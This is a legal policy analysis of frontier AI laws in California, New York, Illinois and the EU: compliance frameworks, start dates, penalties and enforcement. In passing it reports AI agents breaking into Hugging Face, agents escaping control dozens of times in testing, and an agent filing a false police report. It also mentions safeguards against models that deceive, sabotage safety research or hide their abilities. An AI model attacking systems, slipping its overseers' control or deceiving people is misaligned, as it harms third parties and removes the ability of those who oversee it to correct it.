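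Copying the Code can leave gaps in a state framework, however. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model's weights are already public, and METR's template includes this exemption. The states have no such exemption, so a developer's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights, even for a frontier model that is less capable than existing open-weight models.

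OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. It is the company's whole legal framework in California, but in the EU it is the public summary of a fuller one. It doesn't mention New York or Illinois.

OpenAI combined the two legal definitions by using "systemic" for both kinds of risk. Its loss-of-control category, for example, takes the inability to shut down a model from the Code and crimes such as murder and theft from California's law. Since OpenAI does not separate the two kinds of risk, California's Attorney General could argue that its promises about election interference are enforceable there too. It makes few such promises, because it calls its work on harmful manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it, although the Code requires them. The fuller version sent to the AI Office may include tiers.

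The combined text is narrower than the laws in several places. OpenAI's example of severe harm is more than 50 "fatalities", while the states also count serious injuries. OpenAI applies its process to internal models only "in some cases", to address risks from models that get around oversight. The states require frameworks to cover all catastrophic risk from internal use, which would include an employee using a model to help make a weapon. The text also has no clear rule for when a modified model needs a new transparency report.

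Other parts apply only in the EU. OpenAI promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework "for the EU Code of Practice", and names an Irish subsidiary as responsible there. It also commits to consider updating its Model Reports every six months, except when a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception is narrower, applying only if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools are all unchanged.

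Anthropic also uses one public document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for several laws. It published the framework in December 2025 for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and cites it among the documents that address the New York and EU rules. Its December announcement did not list harmful manipulation among the risks covered, but its July 2026 description does. If Anthropic added the topic in between, it probably did so because of the Code, since no state requires developers to cover it.

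Both companies keep their voluntary safety policies separate from these compliance documents, and the contents differ. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company's compliance framework adds cyber offence and nuclear and radiological threats.

Separating a company's legal framework from its voluntary one limits what a state can enforce. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. If the Preparedness Framework counted as OpenAI's legal framework, the promises it makes about high-risk models would be binding. OpenAI has since designated a newer document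 as its legal framework, but an attorney general could reply that the Preparedness Framework also fits the statute's definition, which covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that the law ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is true of commitments in the framework, because a developer must publish any material change and the reasons for it. This requirement doesn't apply to separate voluntary policies, but a developer still can't claim to follow such a policy while ignoring it, because the law bans frontier developers from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

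## Start dates and transition periods

Whether a developer must produce one of these documents depends on when the law took effect and, for some duties, when the developer released the model.

| Date | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Articles 53 and 55 start to apply to newly released models |
| 1 January 2026 | California | SB 53's duties start |
| 19 March 2026 | New York | The first RAISE Act takes effect on paper |
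| 27 March 2026 | New York | Hochul signs the replacement, which moves the start to 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | The Commission can start enforcing the rules for models |
| 1 January 2027 | New York | All duties start |
| 1 January 2027 | Illinois | All duties start except the framework and the audit |
| 2 August 2027 | EU | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois | The framework and audit duties start |

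Developers had very different amounts of notice. California gave them three months after Newsom signed its law, and New York gave them nine months after Hochul signed the replacement. Illinois gave them six months for most duties and almost eighteen for the framework and the audit. The EU gave them more than thirteen months, but the Code of Practice came out only 23 days before the duties began, and the Commission's guidelines only 15 days before.

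### The EU's first year and its older models

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers in the EU had binding duties that the Commission could not yet enforce, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

The Commission also announced in 2025 that if a signatory of the Code didn't carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume it had acted in good faith and work with it towards full compliance. The Commission couldn't fine anyone that year, so the promise matters mainly if the Commission later examines what a signatory did before August 2026.

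That could soon happen. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so any earlier failure to assess the risks fell within the lenient year. OpenAI could invoke the concession in the proceedings that Bloomberg expects. The Commission could reply that the concession was for companies still putting the commitments in place, and that OpenAI had already had almost a year to do so.

The EU's omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, seems not to have changed the dates for general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers over those models began on schedule on 2 August. The omnibus did postpone the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As a result, a firm whose high-risk product kills someone in early 2027 won't yet have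 to report the death under the high-risk rules, but the provider of the systemic-risk model inside the product may have to.

Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines don't require them to retrain these models. A provider that can't establish what data it used without disproportionate effort can disclose and justify the gap.

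This grace period may also cover some newer releases. Because a provider's own later work counts as part of the same model, a provider that released a base model in June 2025 could sell a coding version of it in late 2026 and argue that nothing is due until August 2027. The AI Office might well object, but the argument has decent support in the guidelines. An outside firm that modifies the June 2025 model heavily enough to become a provider can't make this argument, because its version is a new model. Its duties start at once, perhaps before the original provider has to have any documentation to share.

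### New York's eight days in March

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. The legislature finished passing the replacement on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, eight days after the first version was due to take effect.

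The first text was therefore formally in force from 19 to 26 March. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records it as entering into force on 19 March. Its entry on the replacement also lists an act as entering into force that day "with grace period", but describes duties that Hochul had not yet signed into law.

Under the first text, a large developer had to write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy before deploying a frontier model. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, so in theory the text covered a company that started using a new model internally on 20 March.

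The replacement's start date is badly drafted. The section containing the new article takes effect on "the same date" as the first text, and section 3, which took effect on signing, changed that date to 1 January 2027. The drafters evidently assumed that the first text would not take effect before the replacement was signed. Because it did, someone could argue that the new article has applied since March 2026.

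That argument should fail, because it would leave section 3 with no effect. The New York State Senate's online code marks the whole article as effective on 1 January 2027, and so did the copy of the definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) when it was checked in November. The first text hasn't applied since 27 March, because its new start date is also the day its repeal takes effect. New York therefore had the first text in force for eight days, then no frontier AI law for nine months.

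The attorney general could in principle sue over conduct during those eight days, because New York's General Construction Law preserves penalties incurred before a repeal. But a judge would probably be unsympathetic to the claim, since Hochul and the legislature had agreed in December to replace the text. No such case appears to be public.

### Which Illinois duties wait until 2028

Law firms' summaries of the Illinois dates differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's alert names only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as starting in 2027. It later lists transparency reports and incident reports after the words "beginning January 1, 2028", which could suggest that Illinois requires no incident reports before then. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the framework and audit provisions start in 2028.

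The act published by the Illinois General Assembly confirms Wilson Sonsini's account. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only two of its duties start later. The framework duty in section 10(a) begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty in section 10(d) begins on that date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The requirements for transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and the disclosure statement all start in 2027, as do the ban on misleading statements and the staff protections. The rule that large developers' risk summaries must be machine-readable remained in the final act and also starts in 2027.

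In 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarise the risk assessments made under its framework, but won't yet require the developer to have a framework. A developer without one would have nothing to summarise. A developer with a Californian framework would probably have to summarise its assessments, because Illinois defines a framework as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

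Illinois could also act in 2027 against a developer that lied about following its Californian framework, since the ban on misleading statements has no delayed start date. It is less clear whether the state could penalize a developer that year just for breaking the framework. The penalty clause covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and has no delayed start date either, but the duty to comply is in section 10(a), which doesn't apply until 2028, so a court would probably not allow a penalty before then.

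The 90-day rule gives extra time only to companies that qualify late. A wealthy company that starts its first frontier training run on 15 November 2027 must publish a framework by 1 January 2028 but doesn't need an auditor until 13 February. The first audit results could take a while even for established developers, because the act requires a developer to retain an auditor "annually" but sets no date for the first report. It also doesn't specify which period the audit covers, so the first auditor might examine transparency reports from 2027 as well.

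Connecticut's SB 5 copies California's whistleblower protections, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to Wilson Sonsini. The law's ban on retaliation began on 1 October 2026, and large developers must have anonymous reporting channels by 1 January 2027.

### Older models and events under the state laws

None of the three states gives existing models a grace period like the EU's. Incident reporting and the framework cover all of a developer's frontier models, whatever their age. Only a new or substantially modified model needs a transparency report, so California requires none for a model deployed before 1 January 2026 and not substantially modified since. The cutoff for New York and Illinois is 1 January 2027. An older model would not become "new" even if an attorney general argued that a company deploys a model every day it keeps selling it.

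Illinois's definition of a frontier developer may exclude some companies because it covers a person who "trains" a frontier model, while California and New York use "has trained". A company that finished its only frontier model in 2026 and has no plans for another could argue that Illinois doesn't cover it, since the state's general rule on reading statutes extends the present tense to the future but not to the past. But the act regulates the deployment and operation of models, which usually come after training, so a court might read "trains" as describing a type of company. Leading developers couldn't use the argument because they train new models constantly.

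Incidents around New Year's Day raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer learns of a critical safety incident at noon on 30 December 2026. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois would fall at noon on 2 January, but neither state required reports when the developer learned the facts. Courts generally presume that a new duty doesn't apply to earlier events, so the developer probably owes neither state a report. It must still report to California by 14 January. If it learned of the incident on 5 January instead, it should report to all three states, because the duty depends on when the developer learns the facts.

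The revenue threshold creates a smaller problem. Disclosure statements are due on 1 January, before companies have final revenue figures for 2026, which determine whether they count as large in 2027. A company near the threshold will have to file based on an estimate or risk the daily penalty.

### Three models on 1 February 2027

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the Code and offers its models in the EU and all three states. It trains three models from scratch, each with 2 × 10^26 operations. It released Model A in June 2025 and Model B in March 2026, and plans to release Model C in March 2027. By 1 February 2027, Model C has finished training and the developer's staff are using it.

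| On 1 February 2027 | Model A (June 2025) | Model B (March 2026) | Model C (March 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework and incident reports | Framework and incident reports, plus the transparency report published at release | Framework and incident reports, with a transparency report due at release |
| New York | Framework and incident reports | Framework and incident reports | Framework and incident reports, with a transparency report due at release |
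| Illinois | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, with a transparency report due at release |
| EU | Nothing until 2 August 2027 | All duties in Articles 53 and 55 | Notice to the Commission already due, with a Model Report due at release |

The developer also has duties that don't depend on any one model. It must have current disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois, and summarise for each state any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

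Model A's developer has the fewest duties. If a user follows the model's medical advice and dies on 1 February, the developer probably doesn't have to tell any of the four authorities, because one such death isn't a critical safety incident under the state laws and the EU's grace period still applies. Signing the Code probably doesn't change this, because the Code is a way of meeting duties that don't yet cover Model A. Model B's developer would have to report the same death to the AI Office within ten days. Model A's developer also wouldn't have to report a theft of the model's weights that caused no harm, while Model B's developer would have to report one within five days.

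If the developer substantially modifies Model A and releases the new version on 1 February, the result is reversed. All three states require a transparency report that day, but in the EU the developer can argue that the modified version is still an old model.

Model B never needs a transparency report in New York or Illinois, but this makes little difference because anyone there can read the Californian one. If the developer had released the model on 20 March 2026, however, the first version of New York's law would have required a published safety protocol beforehand.

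On the most natural reading of their laws, New York and Illinois require the first quarterly internal-use summary around the end of March 2027. If the developer releases Model C on 15 March, both states could first learn about it from the launch announcement. California might know earlier, because its reporting cycle has been running since 2026.

### The first yearly reports

California's duty to produce an anonymised yearly report on incidents begins on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 1 January 2028. The New York act uses the word "beginning", so its first report could come out later that year. Illinois's deadline is firmer because its agency must produce its first report "by" 1 January 2029. The New York and Illinois acts require the agencies to send these reports to the governor and legislators but don't expressly require publication, though such reports normally become public.

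If a developer reports an incident to Illinois in January 2027, the state need not include it in a report for almost two years. California's first report will give the earliest official count of incidents reviewed by any state, and that count may be very low. Because so few companies are covered, describing even one incident in any detail might reveal which company it involved.

### Temporary differences and lasting gaps

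The staggered start dates are mostly a temporary nuisance. The EU's grace period ends in August 2027, and Illinois's delays end by early 2028. In the meantime, Illinois's delay of its framework requirement makes little difference, because large developers active in California and New York must publish a framework there anyway. The main burden is legal work, such as rewriting a framework for New York one year and preparing for auditors the next.

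California's law leaves a lasting gap in transparency reports for models released before it took effect. The gap is small because few known models from before then exceed 10^26 operations, and developers tend to withdraw old models from sale as newer ones replace them. Anthropic published a system card for one of those few, Claude Opus 4, without any law requiring it. The gap is more serious for open-weight models, since copies stay in use after a developer loses interest. Requiring a short report on any older model still available would easily close the gap.

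In the EU, a provider that withdraws an old model before August 2027 could similarly argue that it has nothing left to bring into compliance. Not much is lost if the model was available only through an API, because nobody can use it any more. The AI Office should be slower to accept the argument for published weights, since withdrawing them changes little.

The states' incident records will have a permanent gap, because New York and Illinois will hold no mandatory reports from before 2027 and California didn't consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable. That break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026, may therefore be missing from all three states' official counts.

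Duties that haven't started are also the easiest to cancel, as happened with the first RAISE Act. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Wilson Sonsini thinks Illinois's law may be more exposed to a federal challenge than California's or New York's because it requires an audit. If Congress or a court blocked that requirement before January 2028, no developer would have had to hire an auditor under any of the three laws.

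## Penalties and enforcement

The three states cap penalties at fixed sums, while the EU's cap rises with a developer's turnover and is hundreds of times higher for the largest developers. No authority appears to have imposed a penalty under any of the four laws.

### The maximum amounts

California allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's repealed text had allowed $10 million and $30 million. In all three states, the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

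The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore, in theory, be fined more than its yearly sales. Other parts of the AI Act limit small firms' fines to the lower of two such figures, but Article 101, which covers these fines, doesn't. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so a ruinous one is unlikely.

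Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue loses control of a frontier model and several people in France die. The developer knows this on the first day and reports it to every authority on the twentieth. The report is late in all three states and under the Code of Practice, which sets a ten-day deadline for a death.

| | Maximum for a first late report | Maximum for a later one | Highest share of yearly revenue |
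|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York | $1 million | $3 million | 0.015% |
| Illinois | $1 million | $3 million | 0.015% |
| EU | $600 million | $600 million | 3% |

This developer takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. California, New York and Illinois together could collect at most $3 million for its first late report and $7 million for the next one.

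The Commission is very unlikely to fine anyone $600 million for a single late report. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, and it can fine only a provider that acted intentionally or negligently. Missing the Code's deadline isn't itself an offence, so the Commission would have to show that ten extra days were an "undue delay" under Article 55. As a rough guide to scale, it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That was about a fortieth of that act's maximum. A fine at the same fraction of the AI Act's maximum would cost the $20 billion developer about $15 million, five times what the three states could collect for a first late report.

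None of the state acts defines what counts as a single violation. A late report is probably one violation however late it is, because New York and Illinois impose daily penalties only for missing or false disclosure statements. A developer that has missed the deadline therefore has little to gain by hurrying, although a court might treat a longer delay as more severe.

How violations are counted matters more when a developer breaks the same promise repeatedly. For skipping a promised test on ten models, California could seek $10 million if each model counts separately, or $1 million if the whole lapse is one violation. New York could seek $28 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. The developer could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows a court's finding on an earlier one, which would reduce the total to $10 million.

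### The gap for smaller developers

California requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause in GovBuddy's text begins "A large frontier developer that fails to publish". New York's clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), also names only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model and no sales must therefore report a fatal loss of control to both states, but faces no civil penalty under either clause if it fails to report, publishes no transparency report or lies about its model's catastrophic risks.

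It is less certain whether Illinois limits penalties to large developers. Morrison Foerster and Latham & Watkins mention no such limit in their summaries, and Latham & Watkins describe "violations of the Act" in general as open to enforcement. The Illinois legislature copied most of its wording from the other two states, so the same limit is likely, but a smaller developer would need to check the penalty section to be sure.

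Other laws partly fill the gap. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices, and courts let plaintiffs count a breach of another statute as one. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general could probably sue a small developer this way for failing to report. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, though a single missed report might not be enough.

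California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. That justifies exempting them from the framework requirement, but not from penalties for failing to report incidents, since a report needs only four items and a start-up's model can be as dangerous as Google's. In the EU, by contrast, the penalties in Article 101 apply to every provider of a general-purpose model.

### Who can bring a case

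Under each state's law, only that state's attorney general can sue for penalties. New York and Illinois also expressly rule out a private right of action, so someone injured by a model can't sue over a missing framework or a late report. Victims can still bring ordinary claims such as negligence, and a developer's broken safety promises might be useful evidence in those cases.

California's act lets only the Attorney General seek the penalty, but it does not expressly rule out private suits. A private plaintiff who has lost money or property could try suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim based on a federal banking law that gave private plaintiffs no right to sue. A plaintiff suing this way could win an injunction or the return of money, but not penalties or damages.

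SB 53 does let safety staff who suffer retaliation sue the developer, the one group that can sue directly, and the court can order the developer to pay their legal fees. An employee only has to show that protected whistleblowing contributed to the developer's action. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that it would have done the same anyway. These whistleblower protections also apply to smaller frontier developers.

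In the EU, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Companies that build on a model can lodge a complaint with the AI Office, and national authorities can ask the Commission to act.

### The Commission's other powers

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model through an API or to its source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept a provider's own commitments and make them binding. Refusing any of these demands can lead to the same 3% fine as breaching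 the main duties.

Withdrawal would cost a large developer more than a fine. If the $20 billion developer made a quarter of its sales in the EU, a ban on all its models there would cost as much as the maximum fine in about six weeks.

The three state acts impose only monetary penalties, and none lets an official order a model off the market for being unsafe. A state attorney general can subpoena records but must ask a court to enforce the subpoena if the company resists. The European Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer, so a developer risks more by stalling the Commission than by stalling California's attorney general.

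### Breaking one's own framework

In California and New York, and in Illinois from 2028, a large frontier developer commits a violation when it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Because the state enforces promises that the developer wrote itself, a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A developer that promises two weeks of outside testing and stops after ten days would violate the law, even if its rivals promise no testing.

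SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false statements, so a developer that breaches its own framework because it misread it has still failed to comply. A careful lawyer will therefore want fewer numbers in the framework and fewer statements of what the developer "will" do.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much a framework's wording matters. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but according to Fortune it also called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it published with the model, where it had interpreted the requirement more narrowly. A court wouldn't have to accept that interpretation. It might even hold the ambiguity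 against OpenAI, as courts often do with whoever drafted an unclear contract.

The penalties are too small to explain much of the vagueness in developers' frameworks, since $1 million is trivial to any company large enough to owe it. Developers have more reason to fear bad publicity and lawsuits that expose internal emails. Vagueness also carries legal risk, because an attorney general can sue over a framework that isn't "compliant", and New York requires detail. The better remedy is for New York's office to specify by rule which promises a framework must contain, so that developers can't reduce their legal risk by promising less.

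### Cases and investigations so far

The Midas Project has made the only public complaint that a developer broke SB 53 itself, and no official action seems to have followed. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws until January.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September as part of his inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) also says his office is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations, and that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

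Bonta sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

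OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute but not SB 53, so Bonta does not appear to be seeking SB 53's penalties. He had good reasons to prefer the older laws, because the Office of Emergency Services had already said that the attack didn't need reporting, and the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require him to connect a misleading statement to catastrophic risk. The penalties could also be larger. He seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. Courts can count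 every misleading message separately, as a California appeals court did in 2022 when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson.

Four advocacy groups also used the Unfair Competition Law that month to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction but no money. It argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and lists incidents such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. The groups must show that they lost money or property themselves. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can rely on resources it spent responding to a threat to its mission. Defendants in California have 30 days from service to answer, so the companies'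 replies were not yet due in early December.

Attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to possible breaches of consumer protection and data privacy laws, which exist in many states without a frontier AI law.

In the EU, the Commission has sent information requests and reportedly plans formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. The first requests went out on 24 August and were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In other areas of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. Article 101 makes no such distinction for general-purpose models, so providers would be unwise to treat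 these requests as optional. Bot Mutiny, relaying Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Neither company's answers are public.

A fine over the Hugging Face attack itself would face an extra obstacle, because the attack ended weeks before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI could argue that EU law forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission could reply that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks already applied in July, and that any breach continued into August. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a company that gave a misleading answer to its requests, since it sent all those requests after its powers began.
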